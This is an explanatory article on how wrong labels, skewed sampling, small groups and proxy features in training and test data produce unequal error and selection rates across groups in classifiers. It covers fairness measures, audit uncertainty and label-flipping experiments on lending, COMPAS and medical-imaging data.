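# How biased training data produces unequal outcomes across groups in trained classifiers

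## What it means for data to cause a disparity

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. For example, it might sort loan applicants into those to approve and those to refuse, or chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. In machine learning, an algorithm rather than a person creates the rule, deriving it from records of past cases. An institution then applies the rule to new cases. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use such rules to make or inform decisions.

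Classifiers often produce different outcomes for different groups of people. Such a difference, called a disparity, is either in how often each group receives a given decision or in how often the classifier makes errors about each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the American case of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

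The common explanation for such results, that the data were biased, may be right but is too vague to act on. Data can have wrong labels, leave people out, or include too few people from one group, and these problems need different fixes. Sometimes the problem lies mostly outside the data.

### How a classifier takes its patterns from examples

Each training example describes one past case by its features (inputs such as income, occupation and debt history) and its label (the recorded value that the classifier should learn to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid). The training algorithm looks for a function that turns features into a score, usually between 0 and 1, with the smallest average loss over the examples. The loss measures how far a score is from the label. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, such as approving applicants who score above it and refusing those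 who score below it.

Suppose 100 past borrowers have identical features, and 55 have the label 1 (repaid) and 45 the label 0. The classifier must give all of them the same score *r*. With squared error, the total loss is 55(1 − *r*)² + 45*r*², which is smallest at *r* = 0.55. The best score is therefore the frequency of positive labels among people with the same features. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes the ideal score as a "statistical lookup table" of such frequencies. Minimizing the loss reproduces patterns in the training data, whether they come from borrowers' finances or from how clerks kept the files.

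If a default and the refusal of a good borrower cost the lender the same amount, the best threshold is 0.5, and all 100 people get loans because their score is 0.55. (If a default costs four times as much, the best threshold is 0.8.) Suppose clerks had wrongly entered 10 of the 55 repayments as defaults. The score would drop to 0.45, and the lender would refuse everyone. Errors in a tenth of the records would reverse every decision, and if these features are more common in one group, that group would bear most of the harm.

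Deleting the column that records group membership does little to prevent this, because other inputs are often proxy features, which partly reveal the group. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States correlated slightly with being female. One such feature reveals little, but a browsing history contains many, and together they predict gender well. An algorithm that used the deleted column can find the same information in the remaining ones and arrive at essentially the same classifier.

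Real data sets seldom contain 100 people with identical features. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so most combinations never appear in the sample. The algorithm has to estimate their scores from similar cases. Different algorithms do this differently, which is one reason the data alone do not determine the outcome.

### Measuring the difference

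Suppose a lender applies a classifier to two groups, and suppose that someone knows who would in fact repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Would repay | 600 | 200 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 480 | 120 |
| Would not repay and get a loan | 80 | 30 |
| **Base rate** | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 200 / 500 = 40% |
| **Selection rate** | 560 / 1,000 = 56% | 150 / 500 = 30% |
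| **True positive rate** | 480 / 600 = 80% | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| **False positive rate** | 80 / 400 = 20% | 30 / 300 = 10% |

The base rate is the share of a group that is truly positive, here the share that would repay. It does not depend on the classifier. The selection rate is the share that receives the positive decision. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier marks positive, and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it marks positive. The equal opportunity difference is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. Here it is 20 percentage points, because the classifier refuses 40% of good borrowers in group B and 20% in group A.

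A simple identity connects the four rates:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The gap in selection rates is 26 points. If group B had group A's error rates, its selection rate would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%, and a gap of 12 points would remain. A perfect classifier would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, leaving a gap of 20 points. Anyone who reports a disparity therefore has to name the measure, since a change that removes the gap in one measure can leave or widen the gap in another.

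Researchers sort the measures into families. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) lists independence (equal selection rates), separation (equal error rates) and sufficiency (people who receive the same decision are equally likely to be truly positive, whatever their group). In the table, 86% of approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 80% in group B, so the classifier fails sufficiency as well as the other two. The families are often incompatible, as Baumann notes, and choosing between them requires judging which inequality matters in the case at hand.

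### From the population to the decision

A chain of steps leads from the people a classifier is about to the decisions it produces:

population → target → label → sample → features → model → decision

The target is the real-world fact that the classifier should predict, and it is easily confused with the label, which is only what somebody recorded. The steps in building a classifier also don't follow automatically from one another. In *Conscientious Classification*, a guide for practitioners, d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019) observe that data scientists spend most of their time on somewhat subjective choices, such as what to predict, where to sample and how to turn scores into a policy, and that discrimination can enter at any of them.

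*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019; final version 2021) gives the best-known classification of these entry points. It distinguishes seven sources, six of which fit on the chain as follows, with lending as the example.

| Step | In lending | Source of harm in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Population and target | Everyone who may apply; whether they would repay | Historical bias |
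| Label | Repayment as the bank's files show it | Measurement bias |
| Sample | The past customers whose files the team obtains | Representation bias |
| Features | Income, occupation, debt history | Measurement bias |
| Model | The fitted score | Aggregation bias, learning bias |
| Decision | Approval or refusal, perhaps by an officer who sees the score | Deployment bias |

Historical bias occurs when the data are measured and sampled perfectly but the world they describe still leads to a harmful model. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups in which the same input means different things. Learning bias comes from modelling choices that widen performance gaps. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than its purpose, as when courts use a forecast of reoffending to set sentence lengths. The seventh source, evaluation bias, is separate from the chain.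 If the test data contain few members of a group, poor performance on that group goes unnoticed.

One kind of fault in the data is *label bias*, a gap between label and target that differs by group. It can come from recording errors or from using a recorded quantity as a stand-in for the target. A hiring example from d'Alessandro and colleagues contains such a stand-in, though they introduce the example for another purpose. Their label is 1 if an applicant received an offer and then stayed at least two years, so a capable applicant whom a prejudiced manager rejected gets a 0, the same as an incapable one.

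*Sampling bias* occurs when a person's chance of being included in the data depends on their group or outcome, so the sample shows patterns that the population lacks. Suresh and Guttag mention infectious disease models that are meant for all adults but built from the records of people who came in for screening because their illness seemed serious enough. More records from the same clinics would have the same skew.

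*Representation bias* means that the data contain too few examples of a group for a model to learn it well. Suresh and Guttag use the term broadly and count skewed sampling as one cause, but there is reason to separate the two, because they also point out that a model trained on a representative sample can still perform badly for a minority. For example, if pregnant people make up 5% of the adults aged 18 to 40 in a medical data set, the model will probably be less reliable for them even if the sampling was perfect.

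A classifier can perform worse on a small group even when the data were collected without mistakes. One reason is that training minimises average loss. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of Suresh and Guttag's framework, expresses this as the expected loss over the distribution of the training data. A group with 5% of the examples contributes 5% of the terms in that average, so when an algorithm must compromise between groups, fitting the other 95% reduces the loss more. The smaller group also provides less data for estimation. In a sample of 1,000, an estimated rate close to one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points for the 50 minority members and about 1.6 points for the other 950.

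### Data as cause, algorithm as cause

To say that the data caused a disparity is to make a claim about an alternative: with different data and the same algorithm, the disparity would be smaller. The matching claim about the algorithm is that with a different algorithm and the same data, the disparity would be smaller. "Algorithm" here includes the type of model, the loss and the fitting procedure. (Whether bias is ever more than a data problem has been the subject of heated dispute.)

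The claim that data caused a disparity is incomplete until someone specifies what different data would have reduced it. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She retrains it with additional records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves for women. Her co-worker has a model that rates job candidates from their résumés and seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds data on many more women, but nothing changes, because his labels are human ratings and the added résumés came with the same kind of ratings. Data caused both disparities, but adding more of the same kind of data reduced only the one in the medical model.

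Experimenters can run this comparison directly with a method called bias injection. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took five tabular data sets and two sets of medical images and injected bias into the training and validation data, leaving the test data unchanged. In some runs they flipped a fraction of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, from none to all. In others they deleted up to all of the group's members, or strengthened the proxies by adding a noisy copy of the group attribute as a feature. They repeated each training run ten times from different random starting points. When the algorithm and the test set stay fixed, a change in the disparity that exceeds the variation between repeats must come from the injected bias.

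Deleting members of the group did less harm than expected from the research literature, while wrong labels combined with proxy features could do much more. However, these faults were introduced artificially, so the results do not show which faults a given real data set already has. The untouched test sets also still contain any errors their original collectors made.

Data and algorithm can both pass the test for the same disparity. With the 100 borrowers, correcting the ten false defaults restores the loans, but fitting a more complex model to the uncorrected labels would not, because 0.45 is the correct estimate given those labels. For a small group whose features relate to the outcome differently than the majority's do, however, either more examples or a model with separate parameters for that group might close much of the gap. The effects of the two changes then need not add up to the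 whole disparity, so researchers have developed formal methods for dividing it.

Some disparities remain even after the records are fully corrected. If group B really does repay less often, a classifier trained on accurate labels and a complete sample will still select its members at a lower rate, because the difference exists in the population. Suresh and Guttag point out that a team may still over- or under-sample on purpose to offset historical bias. That decision depends on a judgment about what the outcomes ought to be, which can't be settled by auditing the records.

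The cause of a disparity determines where to spend money and effort. Label bias requires relabelling the data or choosing a better label, and collecting more data with the same labels wastes money. A shortage of examples requires collecting more. If the model is too rigid to fit two groups at once, developers need to change the model. Baumann warns that organisations often choose quick fixes that temporarily lower the measured disparity without removing its source.

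European Union law is also beginning to require this diagnosis. Article 10 of the AI Act, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must take appropriate measures against the biases they find and identify gaps in the data. They must also state what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which amounts to asking how far the label differs from the target. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. According to Ceccon and colleagues, the Act does not define how providers should carry out the examination.

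These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product legislation, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The regulation also lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and where other data would not suffice.

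## Measuring a disparity when the test data may be biased too

Investigators of a disparity first establish whether it exists and how large it is, usually by running the classifier on a test set (cases held back from training) and comparing the results by group. This comparison can mislead if the test set is too small or if another training run on the same data would have produced a different gap. The test labels may also be wrong in the same way as the training labels, because developers usually split one set of records at random into training and test data. Even an accurate measurement of unequal performance does not prove that the model is at fault.

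### Choosing a measure and counting cases

Auditors should choose a measure that matches the complaint. If people say that a lender turns away good borrowers from group B, the equal opportunity difference addresses this directly, unlike the gap in selection rates. Ideally, auditors should choose the measure before seeing any results. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, warn that auditors can pick whichever measure suits their goals, and ask them to report every measure they tested.

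The measure also determines how many cases the estimate rests on, since a true positive rate uses only the truly positive ones. In the lending table above, the gap of 20 points comes from 600 good borrowers in group A and 200 in group B. Its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 600 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so it runs from 12 to 28 points. With a tenth as many borrowers and the same rates, it would run from −4 to 44 points, which is compatible with no gap at all.

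This formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a classifier approves all 10 good borrowers in a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the rate were known exactly. The Wilson interval, which the performance analysis toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for rates, runs from 72% to 100% here.

Auditors often skip the interval and apply a fixed cut-off, such as a gap of 10 points. Ferrara and colleagues tested this practice on COMPAS and on Adult, a set of US census records for predicting income. They split each data set at random 20 times, trained a classifier on each split and compared selection rates. For one small group in COMPAS, the cut-off flagged a disparity in about half of the splits, whereas a test based on intervals gave the same result in all of them. In Adult, the cut-off missed a large group's gap, which was below 10 points but clearly different from zero.

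A group can be too small for a significance test to detect a disparity. If a classifier rejects half of the population, it must reject at least 9 members of a group of 10 before the gap in selection rates is statistically significant at the 5% level. If it rejects 90% of the population, even a group that it rejects entirely must have at least 35 members for the gap to be significant. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling groups below such limits unresolved rather than fairly treated, and reporting the raw gap, the group's size and the smallest gap that the sample could have detected. Anyone who suspects harm to such a group has to rely on other evidence, such as the features that the procedure uses and documented practice.

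### Repeating the training

These intervals describe one trained model, which is enough to assess how the model in use treats people. Tracing the gap to the training data requires more than one model, because training involves chance, and the same data and algorithm can produce models with different gaps.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small neural networks 50 times per setting. The gap in error rates between groups varied widely from run to run, while the overall score barely changed. Most of the variation came from the order of the training examples, which mainly affected under-represented groups, whose predictions were the least stable.

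Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on resamples of the same training data. For nearly a quarter of the COMPAS test cases, about half of the models predicted one outcome and about half predicted the other. They concluded that most standard benchmarks are close to fair once one allows for this arbitrariness, which casts doubt on earlier findings from single models.

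A larger test set does not remove the error that comes from the choice of random seed in training. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned one speech recognition model with six random seeds. The task was not classification, but the statistical problem is the same. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds, while the 95% interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide. When they enlarged an accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the single-run interval became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds barely changed.

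Numerical precision can also change an audit's verdict when the measured disparity is close to the limit. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, varied the precision while keeping the models and test records the same. In one case the gap in selection rates between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, which turned a fail into a pass under a 5-point limit. But at the decision thresholds they had chosen in advance, verdicts changed only where the confidence interval already contained the limit, so an auditor who reports the interval already shows that the verdict is uncertain.

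### When the test labels are wrong

All of this assumes that the test labels are correct. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 qualified people, and the model approves 80 of them in A and 60 in B. The true positive rates are 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. Suppose also that the records wrongly mark 25 of B's 40 rejected qualified people as unqualified. An auditor who relies on the records would count only 75 qualified people in B, of whom the model approved 60. The measured true positive rate for B would be 60 / 75 = 80%, the same as for A, so the auditor would find no gap.

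The selection rates do not depend on the labels, and they still differ, at 50% in A and 40% in B. But the difference now looks justified, because the recorded base rate is 50% in A and 37.5% in B. A larger test set with the same fault would only narrow the confidence interval around zero.

Wrong labels can also leave a gap unchanged or exaggerate it, depending on which people they affect:

| Qualified people in B whom the records mark as unqualified | Measured true positive rate in B | Measured gap | Measured false positive rate in B |
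|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 100 = 60% | 20 points | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| 25 whom the model rejected | 60 / 75 = 80% | 0 points | 20 / 125 = 16% |
| 15 whom it approved, 10 whom it rejected | 45 / 75 = 60% | 20 points | 35 / 125 = 28% |
| 25 whom it approved | 35 / 75 = 47% | 33 points | 45 / 125 = 36% |

Errors in the test labels could realistically be concentrated among rejected people, since a model trained on labels from the same process may learn to reject the people whom that process mislabels. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it.

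Biased test labels can also lead developers to choose the wrong method for reducing disparities. *ABCFair* (2024) compares such methods on a school performance data set that has both biased and unbiased labels. Methods that offered a better balance of accuracy and fairness on the biased test labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

### Two sets of labels for the same scans

In medical image segmentation, a model classifies each point of a scan as, say, tumour or healthy tissue. This allows a direct test because some scans have both expert and machine-made labels. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used MRI scans of 1,506 breast cancer patients. Each scan had one tumour outline from an expert and another from a segmentation model trained on different data. The age groups had 349 patients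 (up to 40), 754 (40 to 55) and 400 (55 and over), and the researchers balanced them at 349 each.

They trained a model on the expert outlines, using cross-validation so that it was always tested on new patients. Then they compared the same predictions with both sets of labels using the Dice score, which measures how much two outlines overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Expert labels | Machine labels |
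|---|---|---|
| Mean score, youngest group | 0.730 | 0.694 |
| Mean score, oldest group | 0.770 | 0.750 |
| Age gap | 0.0399 | 0.0559 |
| *p*-value for differences between age groups | 0.026 | 0.0049 |
| Youngest group's rate of scores above 0.8, divided by the oldest group's | 0.871 | 0.815 |

The machine labels inflated the gap by 40%. Random variation in training cannot explain this, because the predictions were identical. The paper warns that such labels could mask a disparity, but in this experiment they exaggerated one.

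A smaller gap remained with the expert labels. When Parikh and colleagues gave each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases, the gap was almost unchanged at 0.0361. They concluded that younger patients' tumours, which were 66% larger on average and more variable, are harder to outline. Their evidence against label quality as a cause is weaker. When they replaced the best training labels of the oldest group with machine labels, the gap rose to 0.0571. They regarded this as no meaningful effect, but that is hard to tell because they used only one fixed seed.

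Other experiments found different distortions. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) scored one model's predictions on 76 neck scans against both expert and machine labels. None of 63 tests for group differences was significant with expert labels, but 11 were with machine labels. All 11 were for age, even though the age gap had shrunk from 2.7 to 0.6 Dice points. The machine labels came from a model trained on many of the same expert labels as the model under test, so the two agreed closely. As a result, scores varied four times less within groups, which made a trivial gap statistically significant.

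In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, the closest match to the worked example, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) shrank the outlines of some women's faces in a set of photographs. As the altered share rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women measured on the faulty outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

### Unequal performance from an accurate model

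Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when the labels are right and the data represent the population, even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups that really differ.

Suppose a lender knows only whether applicants have a steady job. In both groups, 80% of applicants with a steady job would repay, as would 30% of those without one. Each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 700 in group A and 300 in group B have steady jobs. The lender approves everyone with a steady job, which is the best available rule if approving someone who defaults costs as much as rejecting someone who would repay. In A, it approves 560 of the 650 applicants who would repay, or 86%. In B, it approves 240 of 450, or 53%. The gap is 33 points, even though the estimated chance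 of repayment is exactly right for applicants with and without steady jobs.

Pfohl and colleagues describe such situations with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Features may cause the outcome, as when a steady job makes repayment more likely, or the outcome may cause the features, as when a disease causes symptoms. In these graphs, group membership is linked to the features or the outcome through unobserved background factors and is not itself a cause. The lending example is a covariate shift, one of four basic cases.

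| Case | What differs between groups | What is the same | What accounts for a performance gap, if the model does not use group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each feature value is | Chance of the outcome, given the features | The features |
| Outcome shift | Chance of the outcome, given the features | How common each feature value is | Neither features nor outcome alone |
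| Label shift | How common the outcome is | Features that the outcome produces | The outcome |
| Presentation shift | Features that the outcome produces | How common the outcome is | Neither features nor outcome alone |

To test whether the features account for a gap, an evaluator can reweight the whole population to match group B's mix of features, then compare the model's performance on it with its performance on B. In the lending example, the true positive rate in the reweighted population is 53%, the same as B's, so the difference in jobs accounts for the gap. In Californian census data, this kind of adjustment explained more of the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income than when they predicted public health insurance coverage.

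Explaining a gap does not justify it, and the lender still refuses 47% of B's good borrowers. The test can also pass a bad model. A rule that approved only people without steady jobs would pass, because it also treats both groups alike among people with the same job status. Pfohl and colleagues also assume that predicting accurately for every group serves the fairness goal, which is not always true.

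If the data are not representative, as with selective labels, comparing groups requires an assumption about who got into the data. In one simulation, truly positive people enter the data with a probability of 50% in one group and 25% in the other, while truly negative people enter with a probability of 80% in both. Suppose each group has 100 positive and 100 negative people, all with identical features. The data will contain about 50 positives and 80 negatives from the first group (38% positive) and 25 positives and 80 negatives from the second (24% positive). A model that predicts 38% and 24% will look perfectly calibrated on any test set collected in the same way, even though the true rate is 50% in both groups.

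Nothing in the selected data reveals the problem. The assumption about selection also determines which measures remain usable. Here a given model's true positive rates would still be correct, because positives go missing at random within each group. But the share of approved people who are truly positive would be wrong. If selection also depended on the features, the true positive rates could be wrong too.

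### What an evaluator can do

The best protection against wrong labels is a small audit sample with more accurate labels. The sample has to include people the model rejected, and whoever relabels the cases should not see the model's decisions. In the worked example, the model rejected 105 people in B whom the records list as unqualified. Rechecking a random 42 of them would uncover about 10 errors, which suggests about 25 among all 105. Allowing for sampling error, the total is probably between 14 and 36, which puts the true gap between 13 and 26 points if the other labels are right.

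Juni and colleagues advise researchers who use some machine-made labels to state which ones they are, and to report the size of a gap as well as its significance. Scores that are much higher and less varied on machine labels than on expert labels are a warning that the machine labels are not independent of the model.

Researchers can also screen for label errors without any clean labels. Parikh and colleagues flagged points in the altered face images where a model confidently disagreed with the label. The rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% with no altered outlines to 15.0% with half of them altered. When every outline was altered, the signal weakened because the model had learned the errors. Disagreement can also mean that a group's images are harder for the model, so this kind of screen helps researchers decide which labels to check but does not replace verified labels.

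Without better labels, an evaluator can calculate how wrong the existing ones would have to be to change the conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive the range of possible error rates for an assumed number of hidden positives. In the worked example, the auditor sees 60 approvals among 75 recorded positives in B. If the records mark another *h* positives as negative, the true positive rate lies between

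60 / (75 + *h*) and (60 + *h*) / (75 + *h*)

depending on whether the model rejected or approved them. With *h* = 20, the range is 63% to 84%, so the true gap could be anything from 17 points against B to 4 points in its favour. Just five hidden positives, all rejected, would open a gap of 5 points.

They applied the method to COMPAS data, which record rearrests rather than all reoffending. They assumed that 12% of white defendants reoffended without being rearrested, enough to raise the white reoffending rate to the rate recorded for Black defendants. To keep the example simple, they treated the records of Black defendants as accurate. Under most ways of dividing these hidden cases between high and low risk ratings, the racial gaps in error rates were larger than the gaps measured from the records.

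Reporting several measures together can expose a problem that is not visible from one measure alone. In the worked example, the report would show equal true positive rates, a 10-point gap in selection rates, and recorded base rates of 50% and 37.5%. The apparent equality depends on whether B's lower base rate is real, so B's base rate is the first figure to check.

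## Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Training data can label some of a group's positives as negatives, which makes the group's recorded base rate too low. Doctors may overlook a disease more often in patients who get worse care, and a prejudiced manager may give low scores to good résumés from one group. A model trained on such records learns to underestimate the rate of positives in that group. The amount of harm, and who suffers it, depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the model can tell the groups apart.

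### From missing positives to a higher bar

Suppose a bank's files are correct for group A but wrongly list a randomly distributed share *f* of group B's borrowers who repaid as defaulters. If applicants with certain features repay with probability *p*, the files record repayment for only (1 − *f*)*p* of those in group B. A model trained to minimize loss reproduces recorded frequencies, so it learns to give those group B applicants a score of (1 − *f*)*p*.

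If the bank approves everyone with a score above 1/2, it approves members of group B only when

(1 − *f*)*p* > 1/2, which means *p* > 1 / (2(1 − *f*))

At *f* = 0.2, an applicant from group B needs a true repayment probability above 0.625 to be approved, compared with 0.5 for group A. At *f* = 0.5, the threshold for group B reaches 1, and the model rejects everyone in the group, however reliably they repay.

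This calculation assumes that the model's inputs reveal who belongs to group B. If they don't, the model learns one score for everyone with the same features. Suppose the groups are otherwise alike and each supplies half of the good borrowers. Then only a share *f*/2 of the good borrowers have wrong labels, and the learned score is (1 − *f*/2)*p*. At *f* = 0.2, the bar is 1 / (2 × 0.9) = 0.556 for both groups.

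The table shows both cases for 500 applicants in each group, with 100 in each of five bands. In each group, 300 applicants would repay.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chance of repaying, and score learned from correct labels | 90% | 70% | 60% | 54% | 26% | 274 / 300 = 91% |
| Score for B if the model can tell the groups apart | 72% | 56% | 48% | 43% | 21% | 160 / 300 = 53% |
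| Score for both groups if it cannot | 81% | 63% | 54% | 49% | 23% | 220 / 300 = 73% |

When the model can tell the groups apart, 114 good borrowers in B and none in A lose loans they would have received with correct labels, and the equal opportunity difference is 38 points. When it can't, 54 good borrowers in each group lose loans, 108 in all, and the difference is zero. The total harm is nearly the same, but it is now spread over both groups, so an auditor who looks only at the difference will miss it.

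Pooling the groups does less damage when the mislabelled group is small. If B supplies a share *s* of the good borrowers with given features, and a fraction *f* of B's good borrowers are wrongly labelled bad, the pooled score is (1 − *sf*)*p*, where *p* is the true probability that an applicant with those features is a good borrower. With *s* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.2, the true probability needed for approval rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, and few applicants are likely to fall in that range.

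Most real models fall between these extremes, because proxy features only partly reveal group membership. Suppose B supplies 90% of the good borrowers in some postcodes and 10% in the others. With *f* = 0.2, the bar is 0.61 in the first set of postcodes and 0.51 in the second. Most members of B face the higher bar, as do the members of A who live in the same postcodes.

If the errors are random, the model still ranks the members of B correctly among themselves, because (1 − *f*)*p* rises with *p*. A bank that knew *f* could correct for the errors by lowering B's threshold to (1 − *f*)/2, or 0.4 in the example. But in practice *f* may vary with the features, as it does when a manager mostly overlooks borderline candidates or those from a particular school. The ranking is then wrong too, and no single threshold can correct it.

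### What happens when researchers flip labels

Ceccon and colleagues measured how large these effects can get in commonly used data by flipping 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels. They trained logistic regression, random forests and support vector classifiers on the tabular data, and two standard neural networks on the medical images (DenseNet-121 for chest X-rays and VGG16 for skin photographs). None of the models received the group attribute as an input.

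The strength of the proxies was measured by the AUC of a second classifier, trained to predict the group from the same inputs. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

The table gives the average equal opportunity difference over ten runs, in percentage points. The tabular results are for logistic regression.

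| Data and groups | Proxy strength (AUC) | None flipped | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays: men, women | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| Adult (income): married, unmarried | 0.989 | 36 | 43 | 62 | 63 |
| Crime (low-crime communities): white, other | 0.985 | 33 | 39 | 62 | 67 |
| Adult (income): men, women | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions): light, dark skin | 0.895 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 |
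| German (credit risk): over 25, younger | 0.794 | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| COMPAS (no reoffence): white, Black | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables (employment): white, other | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

In the Adult dataset, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels to negative lowered their true positive rate from 53% to 40%. Men's rate stayed at 61%, so the gap more than doubled. With 80% flipped, women's rate was 7%, close to the complete rejection that the formula predicts once *f* exceeds one half.

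In COMPAS, where the positive label means that a defendant did not reoffend, flipping all of the Black defendants' positive labels made the models nearly useless for both groups. The true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. Because the two rates fell by similar amounts, the gap in the table barely changed, which makes the flipped labels look harmless. The support vector classifier stopped giving anyone the positive decision, so its equal opportunity difference fell from 18 points to zero.

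The harm was smaller in Folktables, a set of US census records. People recorded as other than white make up 11% of the sample and about a tenth of employed people, so even flipping all of their positive labels removes only about a tenth of the positives. If the groups were indistinguishable, that would raise the threshold for a positive prediction to roughly 0.56. The true positive rate fell from 83% to 75% for white people and from 79% to 66% for everyone else.

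The table suggests that strong proxies cause label bias to produce a gap, but the data sets also differ in group sizes and base rates. Ceccon and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment that varied the proxies within each data set. They removed the feature most closely correlated with the group, retrained, and repeated this until the remaining features predicted the group no better than chance. As the proxies weakened, flipping labels widened the gap less. This change was larger in Adult than in Folktables, where the proxies were weak from the start. The gap can also shrink because the other group does worse, so the result doesn't prove that removing proxies helps the mislabelled group.

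They also asked whether a mislabelled group would be better off left out of the training data. With 20% of its positive labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight comparisons. They conclude that adding people with carelessly made labels can do those people more harm than good. The evidence for this is thin, because the improvement exceeded its standard deviation only for marital status in Adult (13 points, with a standard deviation of 6), and there leaving the group out had narrowed the gap by 7 points even with the original labels. It is safer to conclude that adding people with faulty labels brings no reliable benefit.

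The test sets in these experiments were "unbiased" only in that they were random samples of the original data. In the chest X-ray set, for example, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and nobody corrected them for this study. If the original labels already missed 10% of a group's positives, flipping 20% of the rest would bring the total missed to 28%. The baseline in the first column of results would then already contain label errors, and if the missed positives were mostly people whom the model rejects, the real gaps would be larger than those in the table.

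### How easily images reveal the group

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, derived the same two extremes for a disease that doctors miss more often in one group. They tested the prediction on skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, in eleven combinations of data set and group attribute. The group was much easier for a classifier to identify in some combinations than in others. Classifiers predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.64 from retinal photographs but at least 0.98 from chest X-rays.

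For each combination, the researchers mislabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. They then trained ten disease classifiers on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on unaltered data. In the five combinations where the AUC for predicting a patient's group from the image was below 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. The mislabelled images were a small part of the total, so the mislabelled group mostly benefited from the other group's correct labels. Where the AUC was above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to separate, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

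In one X-ray data set, the network also became less accurate for men when only women's labels were wrong. Jones and colleagues suspect that the network had learned separate rules for the two sexes, which left it with fewer useful examples for men.

These results fit the theory, but some other property of the X-ray data may account for part of the difference, because all six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays and all five below were other kinds of image. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) repeats the argument and still describes the ease of identifying groups as an "overlooked" property of medical data.

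An image can contain information about the group without that information affecting the diagnosis. To test when networks encode it, Jones and colleagues froze each trained disease classifier and retrained only its last layer to predict the group. Among the networks trained on the faulty labels, those whose images contained more information about the group also encoded more of it. There was no significant relationship among the networks trained on the original labels. Wrong labels evidently lead networks to use group information during training, because the group then helps predict the recorded label.

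Parikh and colleagues' face image experiment shows the same effect in segmentation. As they raised the share of women's photographs with shrunken label outlines from none to all, the distance between the network's average internal representations of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0. The initial distance may reflect real visual differences, but the growth came from the labels, because the photographs did not change.

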